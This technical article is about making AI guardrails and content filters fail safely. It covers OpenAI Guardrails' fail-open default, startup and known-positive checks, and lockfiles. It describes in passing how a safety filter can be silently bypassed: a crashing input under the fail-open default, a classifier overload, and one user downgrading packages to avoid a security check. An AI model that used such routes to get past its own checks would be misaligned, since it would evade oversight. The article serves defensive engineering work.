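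OpenAI's *Types* lists the fields of the record that each check returns. `tripwire_triggered` is true if the check found a violation, `execution_failed` is true if the check did not run properly, and two other fields hold the exception and further details. When a check finds a violation, the client raises a `GuardrailTripwireTriggered` exception, which the application can turn into a refusal. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that developers can turn this exception off and handle violations themselves.

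### One request under both settings

Suppose a customer-support chat has a jailbreak check in its input stage. The check asks a small language model to judge each message, and the configuration names a model that its provider has since retired. In simplified form, the code in OpenAI's *Runtime* handles the resulting error like this:

```python
try:
    result = await check.run(context, text)
except Exception as exc:
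    logger.error("%s failed: %s", check.name, exc)
    if raise_guardrail_errors:
        raise
    result = GuardrailResult(tripwire_triggered=False,
                             execution_failed=True,
                             original_exception=exc,
                             info={"checked_text": text})
```

By default, `raise_guardrail_errors` is false, so the library logs an error and returns a record with `tripwire_triggered=False`. The client then returns the model's answer as usual. OpenAI's introductory example prints that answer without checking the records. The same thing happens on every later request until somebody reads the log or corrects the model name.

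With `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, the application gets an exception instead of an answer when a guardrail check hits an error. Python bundles exceptions from concurrent checks into an `ExceptionGroup`, so an `except ImportError` around the call probably won't catch a missing package. `except Exception` will, but if the handler retries with the ordinary OpenAI client, the request skips the guardrails.

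The setting does not affect every fault:

| Fault | Default | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
|---|---|---|
| The check's model no longer exists | Request continues | Exception |
| A package that the check imports when it runs is missing | Request continues | Exception |
| A package that the library imports at start-up is missing | Program stops | Program stops |
| A check's configuration is invalid | `ConfigError` | `ConfigError` |
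| A stage lists no checks | Request continues | Request continues |

The last row follows from the source code, which requires a configuration to have at least one stage but accepts a stage with an empty list. The library then has nothing to run, so it returns no records and therefore no failures. Strict mode also can't catch an error in a custom check that handles its own exception and returns an ordinary "not triggered" record.

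The default appears to be unchanged since OpenAI documented it in autumn 2025, and OpenAI's TypeScript version had the same default. Cankurt's review of OpenAI's library, updated in April 2026, lists version 0.2.1 from December 2025 as the latest release. An operator on a newer version can set the value explicitly instead of relying on the default.

### Which missing packages stop the program

The check for personal data in OpenAI Guardrails uses Presidio, which was originally an optional dependency. The check imported Presidio inside a function that ran only when a request arrived. If somebody forgot to install Presidio, the service started normally, but the import failed on every request. By default, the library counted each failure as "no violation".

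OpenAI's *Make Presidio a required dependency*, a later code change, closed this gap. pip now installs Presidio with the library, and the import is at the top of the file. If Presidio is missing, the program should therefore stop before it serves anyone, whatever the error setting.

The change does not cover the language model that Presidio needs. Presidio relies on spaCy, a text-processing library, and Microsoft's example shows that creating Presidio's analyzer loads a spaCy model. OpenAI's code still creates the analyzer inside the function, when the check first runs. The requirements file in the same change pins spaCy 3.8.7 but lists no language model. It also lists pip, which an earlier comment in the project said was needed to load a spaCy dependency, so the model is probably downloaded when the check first runs.

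A container without internet access could then import every package and start, but fail at the first check. If the failed download raises an ordinary exception, the default setting lets the request through. If it ends the process, `except Exception` does not catch the exit and the service crashes. A team can find out which happens by running the check once in the finished image with the network off.

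The function stores the analyzer only after creating it successfully, so it tries again on each new request. The fault can therefore clear without a restart, unlike the one in the AWS server that skipped its policy check.

### What "fail-safe" means here

OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe mode" and the strict setting "fail-secure mode", but in safety engineering the strict setting would be the fail-safe one. In that field, a fail-safe system moves to a safe state when it breaks, as a train does when a loss of air pressure applies its brakes. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term in much the same way when they recommend "fail-safe defaults".

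A reviewer who sees "fail-safe (default)" could easily assume that a broken check blocks requests, when it actually lets them through. OpenAI's terms match those for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people inside can escape a fire, and a fail-secure lock stays shut. That reason for opening doesn't apply to a content filter, where the danger comes from what gets through. MITRE's phrase "fail functional" would describe the default better.

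### How other products handle a failed check

Mend, a company that sells software-security tools, publishes a library with nearly identical source code and the same default. Mend's *Error handling* describes more explicitly what the default covers, including missing dependencies, invalid model names and network errors. When one of these errors occurs, the request continues and the record has `execution_failed=True`.

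Mend's *Runtime* adds an audit handler that receives every result, including those from failed checks. The audit events have their own `execution_failed` field, so an operator can count skipped checks in one place. Offline mode turns these events off.

However, Mend's library doesn't block anything by default. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, a detected violation only produces a result unless the developer sets `suppress_enforcement=False`. If a developer changed only the error setting, the service would stop when a check was broken but still answer when a working check found a violation.

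Azure OpenAI's content filter also lets answers through when it fails. A customer who wants to block these answers can discard any that arrive with the filter's error object.

Arcjet, another security company, uses both behaviours in one product. Its direct call for screening a user's text fails open, and Arcjet warns that "an ALLOW isn't proof that the rules ran". Developers can call `hasFailedOpen()` to check whether this happened. Arcjet's wrapper for an AI agent's tools blocks the call by default if it can't evaluate the rules. The stricter default makes sense because an unchecked tool call might delete files or send money.

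Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* also tells developers not to signal a refusal by raising an exception inside the guard, because the agent framework's default error handler may suppress the exception.

### The case for failing open

tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a blog post from July 2026, describes the outage that operators fear. The main model was healthy all night, but every request failed for forty minutes because a safety classifier timed out and the error handler returned a refusal. The post calls this a recurring pattern but names no company, so it is no guide to how often it happens.

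The arithmetic supports the worry. A service that fails closed works only when the model and all its checks work. Suppose the model is available 99.9% of the time, each check is available 99.5% of the time, and they fail independently. Over a 30-day month, the expected downtime is:

| Checks that fail closed | Downtime |
|---|---|
| None | 43 minutes |
| One | 4.3 hours |
| Five | 18.5 hours |

If one answer in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example, refusing every request during an outage that covers 10,000 requests turns away 9,990 harmless ones to stop ten harmful answers. Some of the harmless requests may be urgent, such as a question about a drug interaction. Operators therefore have a reason besides money to fail open during a short outage.

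tianpan.co adds that failing closed gives attackers a way to take a service down. The post cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, wrongly block more than 97% of the requests that contained them. But in that attack the classifier runs and returns a wrong verdict, so a service that fails open would block the requests too. Overloading the classifier would be a better example, though against a service that fails open the same attack switches off the filter.

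### Why a missing package is different

This argument assumes that outages are short. A classifier that times out usually recovers, but a missing package stays missing until somebody installs it. If the service fails closed, users complain within minutes of the deployment and the team can roll it back. If it fails open at 10,000 requests a day, about 300 harmful answers get through in a month, possibly without anyone noticing.

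The argument also depends on failures being random. But a user may find an input that crashes the check, perhaps a message longer than the check's model accepts. With the default setting, that user can then bypass the check at will.

An alarm on the share of skipped checks solves much of the first problem, because a check with a missing package fails on every request, while occasional time-outs affect only some. If the alarm leads to a repair within ten minutes, about 70 requests go unchecked, and the expected number of harmful answers is 0.07. If nobody responds for eight hours, the expected number is 3.3. The alarm won't help much against the user with the crashing input, who may trigger only a few failures.

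So failing open seems defensible for a brainstorming tool whose operators respond to alarms, but hard to defend for a chatbot used by children or an agent that makes payments. A post on tianpan.co recommends choosing separately for each part of a product by comparing the harm from a missed block with the harm from a false outage. As a compromise, it also suggests falling back to a simpler check, such as a search for text patterns, when the main one fails.

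### Choosing for each check

OpenAI's `raise_guardrail_errors` setting applies to all of a client's checks at once. A team that wants to treat them differently can leave it off and read the records:

```python
REQUIRED = {("input", "Jailbreak"), ("output", "NSFW Text")}

ran = {(r.info.get("stage_name"), r.info.get("guardrail_name"))
       for r in response.guardrail_results.all_results
       if not r.execution_failed}
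skipped = REQUIRED - ran
if skipped:
    send_alert(skipped)
    answer = REFUSAL
else:
    answer = response.llm_response.output_text
```

This code releases an answer only if every required check ran, so it also catches a stage with an empty list. It relies on each check recording its own name. If a custom check doesn't, the code refuses the request, and the developer will soon find the mistake.

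OpenAI also lets developers supply a function that receives each result, which is convenient for counting failures. An exception raised in that function will not stop the request, because the library catches and logs it.

If a check that removes personal data fails under the default setting, the client still calls the model, presumably with the original text. Reading the records afterwards is too late, because the data may already have left the company. A redaction check therefore needs strict mode. One way to do this is to run it separately beforehand with OpenAI's `check_plain_text` function, which accepts `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, and leave the other checks on the default.

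The failure record can also expose personal data that a redactor was supposed to mask. OpenAI describes `checked_text` as a field that may hold the processed text, which for a redactor would be the masked version. When a check crashes, the library fills that field with the original input. An application that logs `checked_text` without first checking `execution_failed` could store the phone numbers it meant to remove.

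## Checks that stop a service when its protection is missing

A start-up check is code that runs at import or launch and stops the service unless a safety component is present and working. The resulting outage forces someone to fix a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. Hugging Face's `transformers` library has had a similar check since 2025 that stops programs from loading certain model files with an unsafe version of PyTorch. Some users upgraded when it stopped them, and at least one bypassed it.

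### A safe mode that could still run code

PyTorch's `torch.load` function reads saved models, which usually contain pickle data. Passing `weights_only=True` limits what that data can run. According to PyTorch's *`torch.load` with `weights_only=True`*, this setting allows only the functions and classes needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and a few simple types, and stops the file from importing anything else.

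In April 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) described a critical flaw in the `weights_only=True` setting, CVE-2025-32434, which the researcher Ji'an Zhou had found. In every PyTorch version before 2.6.0, a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. As Alexander Lent explains in a comment on Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a bug report for Fedora Linux, PyTorch still accepted an old tar-based file format that it could only load unsafely, and it loaded these files regardless of the setting.

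The flaw also made a fix in vLLM ineffective. Its developers had addressed an earlier vulnerability by adding `weights_only=True`. According to a copy of vLLM's advisory published by Corgea, this did not work in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, and a default vLLM installation came with 2.5.1. Nothing in vLLM's own code would have alerted an operator that the fix depended on the PyTorch version.

Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition models, responded with *Community Notice*, a forum post advising people to upgrade or assess their own risk, which helps only those who read it. The `transformers` developers instead made the upgrade a requirement in the code, through Cyrilvallez's change *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue*.

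### What the check refuses

Hugging Face's *Import utilities* (2022), a source file that developers have updated many times since, contains the check. Shortened, it reads:

```python
def check_torch_load_is_safe():
    if not is_torch_greater_or_equal("2.6"):
        raise ValueError("... upgrade torch to at least v2.6 ...")
```

The full message includes an explanation of the problem, a link to the vulnerability report, and a note that the restriction does not apply to safetensors files, which store arrays of numbers without pickle data. The check raises a `ValueError`, so a handler that catches only `ImportError` won't hide it.

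Error traces from users show that the main loading function runs the check only if `weights_only` is true, which gives these results:

| File and setting | PyTorch below 2.6 | PyTorch 2.6 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, `weights_only=True` | `ValueError` | Loads with restrictions |
| Pickle, `weights_only=False` | Loads, and can run code | Loads, and can run code |
| Safetensors | Loads | Loads |

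The middle row makes sense because a developer who sets `weights_only=False` has accepted that the file can run code. But a developer who only wants to get rid of the error can also do so by choosing this more dangerous setting.

The check fails closed. If `transformers` cannot find PyTorch or parse its version number, the comparison returns false and the check raises its error. It also rejects development builds of 2.6, because Python's version rules place them before the final release. The environment variable `TRANSFORMERS_DISABLE_TORCH_CHECK` controls a different group of checks and does not turn this one off, despite its name.

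A version check can reject a package that has already been repaired. In December 2025 Lent proposed a patch for Fedora 42, whose PyTorch package was older than 2.6. If Fedora repairs that package without changing its version number, `transformers` will still not load pickle files with it.

The version check also protects only the calls that developers placed it in front of. The January 2026 Transformers change *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* repaired a call that restores the random-number generator's state when training resumes. The call lacked `weights_only=True`, and the `safe_globals()` wrapper around it did nothing with PyTorch versions before 2.6. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1839*, a malicious checkpoint could run code through this call on those versions, so the version check apparently did not protect it.

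### Upgrading, asking for help and downgrading

The check stopped a public demo on Hugging Face with exit code 1 and an error message. In *用pipelin加载运行modelscope上的模型,被要求升级torch2.6*, nick0182624428 (2025) hit the same error with a Stable Diffusion model and asked how to solve it. Three days later, someone suggested a cloud notebook with PyTorch 2.6. The check's developers had presumably hoped users would move to that version.

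Upgrading is harder for people with old software. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user who had to stay on version 2.1.2 reported a series of test errors after trying to copy ten code changes into it. The reply was that backporting the fix to such an old version made little sense, and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models.

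The clearest case of someone removing the check is in *老环境配置记录modelscope* (2025), a user's notes on configuring an old environment. The user was training a text-labelling model with AdaSeq, a library the user thought had not been maintained for two years. `transformers` stopped the program and required PyTorch 2.6. But PyTorch 2.6 also made `weights_only=True` the default, so it rejected a file that used a NumPy function outside the allowed list. The user recorded that upgrading PyTorch and adding the function to the list did not work.

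The solution that did work was this:

```
pip install torch==2.3.1 transformers==4.48.3 modelscope==1.29.1
```

Version 4.48.3 of `transformers` came out in February 2025, before the check existed, so the program ran with a vulnerable PyTorch and no error. This may have done no harm if every file came from a trusted source, but the same environment would also load an untrusted file without an error.

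Nobody in these discussions edited the check out of the library, and one downgrade isn't enough to tell how often people bypass it this way. But downgrading is easier than editing the library, and a reviewer would see three ordinary version pins rather than the removal of a security check.

Users may also blame a well-known check for unrelated faults. In *model weight issue*, krupali4655 blamed the check for a failed load while using PyTorch 2.6, which passes it. The load had stopped at 0% without a message, whereas the check always gives one.

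### A check that belongs to the service

A check inside a library disappears when somebody installs an older version that lacks it. A service can avoid this by keeping a check in its own code, as in the example below for an invented filter, `calmfilter`. The example assumes that the service passes every answer through a function called `screen`, which returns either the answer or the fixed text `REFUSAL`.

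```python
from importlib.metadata import version
import calmfilter                               # presence

TESTED = {"calmfilter": "1.8.2", "tokenkit": "2.4.2"}
MUST_BLOCK = "You are a pathetic idiot and everyone hates you."
MUST_PASS = "The library opens at nine on Saturdays."

def check_filter():
    for name, tested in TESTED.items():         # tested version
        if version(name) != tested:
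            raise RuntimeError(f"{name} {version(name)} is untested")
    if screen(MUST_BLOCK) != REFUSAL:           # known positive
        raise RuntimeError("the filter missed its test sentence")
    if screen(MUST_PASS) != MUST_PASS:
        raise RuntimeError("the filter blocked a harmless sentence")
```

The service calls `check_filter()` outside any `try` block before it accepts requests. The import confirms that Python can find and load the package. The loop checks that the installed versions are ones the team has tested, including the version of `tokenkit`, which the filter needs. The insult is a known-positive test, a harmless input that a working component must flag.

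The harmless sentence about the library is just as necessary. If `screen` fails closed, returning `REFUSAL` whenever the filter crashes, then a filter that crashes on every input would still pass the test with the insult. Only the harmless sentence would reveal the fault.

Both sentences go through `screen` because `screen` handles real answers. A direct call to `calmfilter.is_harmful` could succeed even if `screen` ignores the result or has an error handler that treats every exception as harmless.

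The exact version list will stop the service after even a trivial upgrade. If the same function runs as the last step of the image build, most of these failures will occur there, before they affect users. The team can then run its tests and add the new version to the list.

Toolkits can make the presence and version checks easier to write. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling what chatbots do, has four helper functions for optional packages. According to *nemoguardrails.imports*, three import a package and raise an error by default if it is missing. The caller can choose `'warn'` or `'ignore'` instead and may then get `None`, as in the `calmfilter = None` pattern. The fourth only returns true or false, so the caller still has to decide what to do if the package is missing.

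Raising an error is the right default for a safety component. The helper `import_optional_dependency` can also reject a package older than a specified minimum version. That check would not have helped with ModelScan, which failed because NumPy was too new.

### Which faults each part would catch

The table applies the three parts of the check to faults from earlier sections, assuming a team adapts the test input to each component.

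| Fault | Presence | Tested version | Known positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A `try` block hides a missing filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| pip backtracks to an old release of the filter | No | Yes | Only if the old release misses the test input |
| A second install command replaces the filter's dependencies | Only if the import fails | Yes, if they are on the list | Only if detection fails |
| `openai-guardrails` overwrites part of `guardrails-ai` | Only if the check imports `Guard` itself | No | Yes |
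| The watermark package is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a detector run on a finished picture |
| A stand-in object replaces the watermarker | No | No | Yes, with the same detector |
| NumPy 2.3 breaks the model-file scanner | No | Yes, if NumPy is on the list | Yes, with a `.npy` file |
| A guardrail check names a retired model | No | No | Yes |
| A new default shifts a retrained classifier's scores | No | Yes, if the list covers the training environment | Probably not |
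| The filter starts timing out an hour after launch | No | No | Only if the test repeats |

The known-positive test catches the widest range of faults because it does not require guessing the cause. The version check is still useful because it can detect an outdated filter that recognises an obvious insult but misses a newer category of harmful content, and its error message identifies the package to fix.

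### What the antivirus test file can and cannot prove

Antivirus users have had a standard known-positive test since the 1990s. EICAR, a European organisation for antivirus research, publishes a 68-character MS-DOS program that only prints a line of text, but antivirus makers have agreed to treat it as a virus. Anyone who installs a scanner can test it by saving the file. If no alarm comes, the scanner is off or is not watching the folder where the file was saved.

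The insult in `check_filter` is meant to show only that the filter is running and that `screen` acts on its verdict. A filter that passes this test may still miss most harmful answers, just as a virus scanner that detects the test file may still miss most real viruses. Measuring how many harmful answers the filter catches requires a large set of labelled examples.

A fixed test string works well for antivirus software because scanners can recognise it much as they would a known virus. It would suit a neural classifier less well because, if the filter's developers added a special rule for the string, that rule could keep working after the classifier had failed to load. Testing with an ordinary sentence that the classifier has to judge avoids this problem.

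The test sentence should score far above the filter's cut-off, so that small numerical differences between machines don't cause false alarms. If the cut-off is 0.80, a sentence that normally scores 0.99 is a better choice than one that scores 0.82. A team can also record the usual score and raise an alarm when it changes a lot. This might reveal a changed default even when the filter still flags an obvious insult.

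A library with several detectors needs a test for each. An insult tests LLM Guard's toxicity scanner but not its personal data scanner, which needs an input such as an invented phone number. For a redactor, the test has to check that the number is missing from the output.

### Checks that Python removes

A developer might write the known-positive test more briefly:

```python
assert screen(MUST_BLOCK) == REFUSAL
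```

This works in an ordinary session. But with the `-O` option, Python skips every `assert` statement, including the one that calls `screen`, so the service starts without running the test. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` has the same effect, and a container's base image can set it without changing the start command.

An explicit `if` and `raise` survive both. `transformers` checks for PyTorch this way. The same source file uses `assert` to catch a caller who asks for two contradictory kinds of hardware. Developers are likely to find that programming mistake before release.

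Test tools can also disable a check. The testing program pytest has a function, `importorskip`, that skips a test if a package is missing. This is useful for optional features, but a filter test that starts with `pytest.importorskip("calmfilter")` will not fail when the filter is absent. A similar mistake is easy to make with the watermark, because the package that adds it also supplies the usual detector. If that package is missing, a test that runs only "if the detector is available" is skipped and doesn't report the missing watermark.

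### A commit guard without its rules

*When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block*, a first-hand account revised in September 2026, describes a check that failed because of one of its dependencies. The guard scanned each commit, including those by AI agents, for passwords and confidential terms before Git accepted it. Although it protected code repositories and did not filter a model's answers, it failed in much the same way as an optional content filter.

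A shell script got the list of forbidden patterns from a Python helper, which needed the package PyYAML. The author's machine had three Python interpreters. The usual one had PyYAML, but a session with a different search path could pick one that did not. The script contained a line of this form:

```
eval "$(python3 helper.py)"
```

When the helper crashed, it produced no patterns. The shell evaluated an empty string, which counts as success, and the script ran as if there were nothing to look for. Git then accepted the commit. An error message appeared in the commit output, but nobody saw it at the time. The author learned only from a later audit that the guard had been weakened for some time, and the account does not specify how long.

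The repaired script stops the commit if the helper returns an error, if its output lacks a completion marker, or if the list of patterns is empty. The author also rewrote the helper to use only Python's standard library and confirmed that it produced the same patterns under all three interpreters.

`check_filter` follows the same principle. `importlib.metadata` comes with Python, and comparing exact version strings needs no other package. Comparing ranges would normally require `packaging`, which does not come with Python. Using it would be acceptable as long as the service stopped if `packaging` was missing.

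The author had to fix another flaw of the same kind. The script used the search tool `grep` to remove permitted matches from its findings, followed by `|| true`. An invalid search expression made `grep` fail with no output, but `|| true` made the command report success anyway. This left the list of findings empty, as if every match had been permitted. `grep` normally returns 1 when it selects no lines and 2 when an error occurs, so a script can tell the two apart if it keeps the exit code.

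The account recommends testing such repairs by deliberately breaking the guard in an isolated environment. For `calmfilter`, a team could build an image without `tokenkit` and confirm that the service does not start. Without this test, which takes a few minutes, the check runs only when everything is in order.

### Faults that begin after launch

A start-up check runs once, so it cannot detect a filter that runs out of memory later. It also cannot help if somebody deletes the line that calls it. Git similarly ignores a commit hook whose file isn't executable.

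Repeating the known-positive test from outside the service solves both problems. If a monitoring program sends the test sentence through the live service every ten minutes and checks that the service refuses it, then at 10,000 requests a day, up to about 70 answers could go out between a failure and the next test. Under the earlier assumptions, it would take roughly 3,000 answers, or about seven hours, for the count of blocked answers to look suspiciously low. The repeated test also works at night and on quiet internal tools, where that count is least useful.

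The monitoring program needs a way to submit a fixed answer, since the chat model can't be relied on to produce the insult. A private test address that calls `screen` is enough, as long as it runs in the same processes as real traffic. If the service has eight worker processes, each with its own copy of the filter, a test that reaches one of them doesn't check the other seven.

The monitor can also stop working. The commit-guard account describes a separate health check for this, called a "doctor", that runs at installation, at the start of each working day and on every new machine. It recommends recording when the last check finished and treating missing, old and failed results as different problems. A dashboard that keeps showing the last passing result would hide the first two.

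All of these checks can raise false alarms. If an obstacle leaves people no workable way forward, they may revert to an older version, as the user who went back to PyTorch 2.3.1 did. The commit guard twice blocked its author's own work because files that defined forbidden patterns also matched them. The author added narrow exceptions for those files and left the rest of the guard on. If a filter fails the version check after an urgent security update, the team can similarly add the new version to `TESTED` and keep the known-positive test in place.

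## What a lockfile fixes and what it leaves open

The version check in `check_filter` stops a service that contains an untested version of the filter or of `tokenkit`. A lockfile can keep that version out of the image by listing the exact files to install, so that the installer doesn't choose versions itself.

### What an entry records

Python's packaging tools long had separate lockfile formats. uv writes `uv.lock`, and Poetry, another tool for managing a project's packages, writes `poetry.lock`. Cannon (2024), in *PEP 751*, proposed a common format called `pylock.toml`, which Python's developers accepted on 31 March 2025. An entry for the invented filter might look like this, with the hash shortened:

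```toml
[[packages]]
name = "calmfilter"
version = "1.8.2"
dependencies = [{name = "tokenkit"}]

[[packages.wheels]]
path = "wheels/calmfilter-1.8.2-py3-none-any.whl"
size = 48213
hashes = {sha256 = "5d1f..."}
```

A wheel is a package in ready-to-install form. Most locks give the wheel's download address, but this one gives a local path. The hash is computed from the file's contents, so changing a single byte produces a different hash. `tokenkit` and the arithmetic package have their own entries because a lock includes transitive dependencies. These can make a lock long, and the one for two command-line tools in *28th April 2026* (Willison, 2026) is 519 lines.

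In the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification*, an installer first checks the Python version and platform against any limits in the lockfile, and must raise an error if either doesn't fit. It then fetches each listed file, checks its size and hash, and installs it. The `dependencies` line is only for auditing, and installers must not use it. The resolver therefore can't backtrack to an old release.

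The installer can still leave out a package without reporting an error. An entry may have a marker, a condition such as a particular operating system or a selected extra, and the installer skips the entry if the condition is false. By default it selects no extras. If a project puts its filter in an extra called `safety`, a default install leaves the filter out of the image even if the lockfile lists it with its hash.

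### Support in pip and uv

pip can write and read `pylock.toml`, but both features are experimental. The command `pip lock` creates a file that pip guarantees only for the current Python version and platform, so a lock made on a developer's Mac may not suit a Linux server. Since version 26.1, from April 2026, pip can also install from such a file with `-r pylock.toml`. PyPA's *Announcement* of that release, from the group that maintains pip, warns that the feature may change a lot or disappear. Version 26.2 followed in the summer and made these installs respect a cut-off date for uploads, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026).

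uv uses `uv.lock` for its own projects and can export it as `pylock.toml`. It can install from the common format too, though *Help me shake out pip-lock*, a 2026 forum thread, mentions that it prints an experimental-feature warning. For now, a team that uses uv throughout has little reason to switch from `uv.lock`.

uv also has two ways to install from a lock. As Astral, which develops uv, explains, `uv pip install` leaves unlisted packages in place, while `uv pip sync` makes the environment match the lock exactly. The exact match is better for repeatability. But if a build script installs the filter with a separate command and runs `uv pip sync` afterwards, uv removes the filter because the lock doesn't list it.

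### Hash checking

Teams that use pip can get much of the same protection from an older format, a requirements file with hashes:

```
calmfilter==1.8.2 --hash=sha256:5d1f...
tokenkit==2.4.2 --hash=sha256:90ac...
```

According to pip's *Secure installs*, if the file contains even one hash, every package must have a hash and an exact version, including transitive dependencies. MLflow, a project that makes tools for managing machine-learning models, recommends on its *secure installs* page generating the file with `pip-compile --generate-hashes` and installing it with `--require-hashes`. Without that option, pip will accept a file from which somebody has removed all the hashes.

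Hash checking can detect that a dependency of the filter is missing, but not that the filter itself is missing. If a developer deletes the `tokenkit` line, pip stops because `calmfilter` needs a package that has no hash. If the developer deletes the `calmfilter` line instead, pip installs `tokenkit` and reports success.

pip 26.2 added `--no-require-hashes` for projects that combine hashed packages with local folders or code repositories. pip then checks only the hashes it finds, so a team that uses the option for one local package also loses the error for an unlisted dependency.

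A matching hash proves that the file is the one the team locked. This protects against tampering with the download, even if an attacker has taken over PyPI since then. pip's *Repeatable Installs* notes that PyPI already prevents publishers from replacing a file without changing the version number, so the hash adds less protection against accidental changes. The hash will still match if the file was already faulty or malicious when the team locked it.

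### When an outdated lock stops the build

Packaging tools treat a lockfile as outdated when it no longer matches the project's declared requirements. The age of the packages doesn't matter, so a two-year-old lockfile full of old releases can count as up to date.

Suppose a developer adds `calmfilter` to the requirements and forgets to regenerate the lock. The outcome depends on the command in the build script:

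| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `poetry install` | Stops with an error |
| `pipenv install` | Updates the lock and installs the filter |
| `pipenv install --deploy` | Stops with an error |
| `uv sync` | Updates the lock and installs the filter |
| `uv sync --locked` | Stops with an error |
| `uv sync --frozen` | Succeeds without the filter |

The Poetry and Pipenv rows come from *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the source code and documentation of seven package managers. It finds that Pipenv's ordinary install may also choose new versions of other packages and silently rewrite the lockfile, which brings back version drift. It recommends Poetry over Pipenv for projects that need strict checks.

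The last row is the dangerous one for a safety component because `--frozen` makes uv treat the lock as correct without comparing it with the requirements, according to Mintlify's copy of the command reference. If the service imports `calmfilter` inside a `try` block, it then starts without the filter. A developer could easily choose `--frozen` for safety because the name sounds at least as strict as `--locked`. The flag is reasonable in a final build step if an earlier step has already run `uv lock --check`.

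### One service, rebuilt after six months

A team tests its chat service on 2 March with `calmfilter` 1.8.2 and `tokenkit` 2.4.2. The filter requires `tokenkit>=2.4.2,<3.0.0`, and the service imports the filter with the usual guard. In May, `tokenkit` 2.4.3 fixes a security flaw. In July, `tokenkit` 2.5.0 renames a function that `calmfilter` imports. On 2 September, someone changes the service's welcome message and rebuilds the image.

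| | No lock | Lock from March | Lock updated and tested in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokenkit` version | 2.5.0 | 2.4.2 | 2.4.3 |
| Filter | Import fails and the guard hides it | Works as in March | Works |
| Security flaw | Repaired | Still present | Repaired |

Without a lockfile, a change to the welcome message turns off the filter, and nobody reviewing that change would think to check for this. Pinning `calmfilter==1.8.2` in the requirements would not have prevented this, because the harmful change was in a package that `calmfilter` depends on.

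The March lock keeps the filter working but also keeps the flaw. The team's first attempt to update the lock selects `tokenkit` 2.5.0, and the known-positive test fails. To reach the last column, the team then limits `tokenkit` to versions below 2.5 and gets 2.4.3.

A team that never made a lockfile can still try to recover the March environment with pip's `--uploaded-prior-to` option, added in version 26.0, which ignores packages uploaded after a given date. ichard26 (2026), in *whats new in pip 26.0*, suggests it for old projects whose dependencies no longer install correctly. If the filter works after an install with a cut-off of 3 March but fails after an install without one, a newer package is the likely cause. The recovered environment may differ from the original if the team has changed its Python version or a publisher has deleted a release.

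A lockfile can also fail when a release it pins is deleted. One developer gave Gamage and colleagues an example in which a publisher releases a library version at 9:00, someone locks it at 9:30, and the publisher deletes it at 10:00. Everyone who then installs from that lock gets an error. The developer thought this early error was sometimes desirable, and it is easier to notice than a missing filter. A team that needs to rebuild anyway can keep its own copies of the packages.

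### What changes underneath an unchanged lock

The lock's entries cover Python packages. If `calmfilter` downloads its classifier from Hugging Face when it first runs, the March and September images can contain identical code and still use different classifiers. A developer can prevent this by naming an exact revision of the model:

```python
from_pretrained("example/calm-classifier", revision="<commit hash>")
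```

Copying the weights into the image also works, and avoids a failed download at start-up.

A lockfile can cover part of the GPU software. PyTorch's usual Linux packages bring in many of Nvidia's CUDA libraries as Python packages, which a lockfile can include. But the graphics driver is installed on the host machine, and other system libraries come from the container's base image. A team can fix the base image by its digest, a hash of the whole image, but has to track the driver separately.

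A lockfile also doesn't fully fix packages that pip compiles during installation, because the hash covers the source code, but the result also depends on the compiler and build tools. Some teams fix the versions of the build tools in an ordinary constraints file, but since pip 26.2 that file no longer affects the separate environments in which pip builds packages, so they need `--build-constraint` instead. The option `--only-binary :all:` avoids the problem by refusing packages that need building.

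A remote filter can change or disappear without any change to the image. The repeated known-positive test can reveal this.

The lockfile also doesn't stop code from swallowing errors, though fewer of those errors will come from imports that break after an upgrade.

### Locking in a missing filter

A lock can also preserve a mistake. Suppose a developer removes `calmfilter` to clear a dependency conflict, intending to put it back, and then generates the lock. Every hash matches, and `uv sync --locked` passes because the requirements don't include the filter either, so each rebuild produces the same service without the filter's protection.

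`pip freeze`, which lists the installed packages with their exact versions, can preserve a broken filter in the same way. If a team runs it after the two-command installation of LLM Guard and vLLM, the list contains LLM Guard alongside versions of PyTorch and `transformers` that LLM Guard's requirements exclude. An ordinary installation from that list would stop with a conflict. But pip's documentation suggests adding `--no-deps` when installing from a complete list, as an extra safeguard against installing unlisted packages. That option also skips the dependency check, so the build needs to run `pip check` afterwards to catch the conflict.

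Reviewers may not spot a missing entry. Both of the Python developers whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed about the lockfiles they commit complained about length. One found the changes annoying to review and got little out of it, and the other was much more likely to review the shorter requirements file. A few lines of code can do this part of the review:

```python
import tomllib

REQUIRED = {"calmfilter", "tokenkit"}
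with open("pylock.toml", "rb") as f:
    locked = {p["name"] for p in tomllib.load(f)["packages"]}
if REQUIRED - locked:
    raise SystemExit(f"missing from the lock: {REQUIRED - locked}")
```

This check belongs in the build, before installation. It does not evaluate markers, so a filter required only by an unselected extra would pass. The team therefore still needs `check_filter` in the finished image.

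### Who locks, and why some developers don't

Gamage and colleagues also counted lockfiles in 4,859 active GitHub projects with at least 42 stars, ten contributors and 300 commits. Among the 314 Python projects that used Poetry, 263 (84%) had committed a lockfile, as had 25 of the 29 that used Pipenv. These figures probably overstate how common lockfiles are in Python, because they cover only projects that use a tool that creates a lockfile by default and exclude those that use pip with a plain requirements file.

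The researchers then interviewed 15 developers who worked in several programming languages. Six of the nine who committed lockfiles gave identical builds as their main reason. Of the six who didn't, four said their project was a library. A library's lockfile applies only to its own developers, and its users install whatever versions the declared ranges allow. One developer therefore thought a lockfile would create a "false sense of security".

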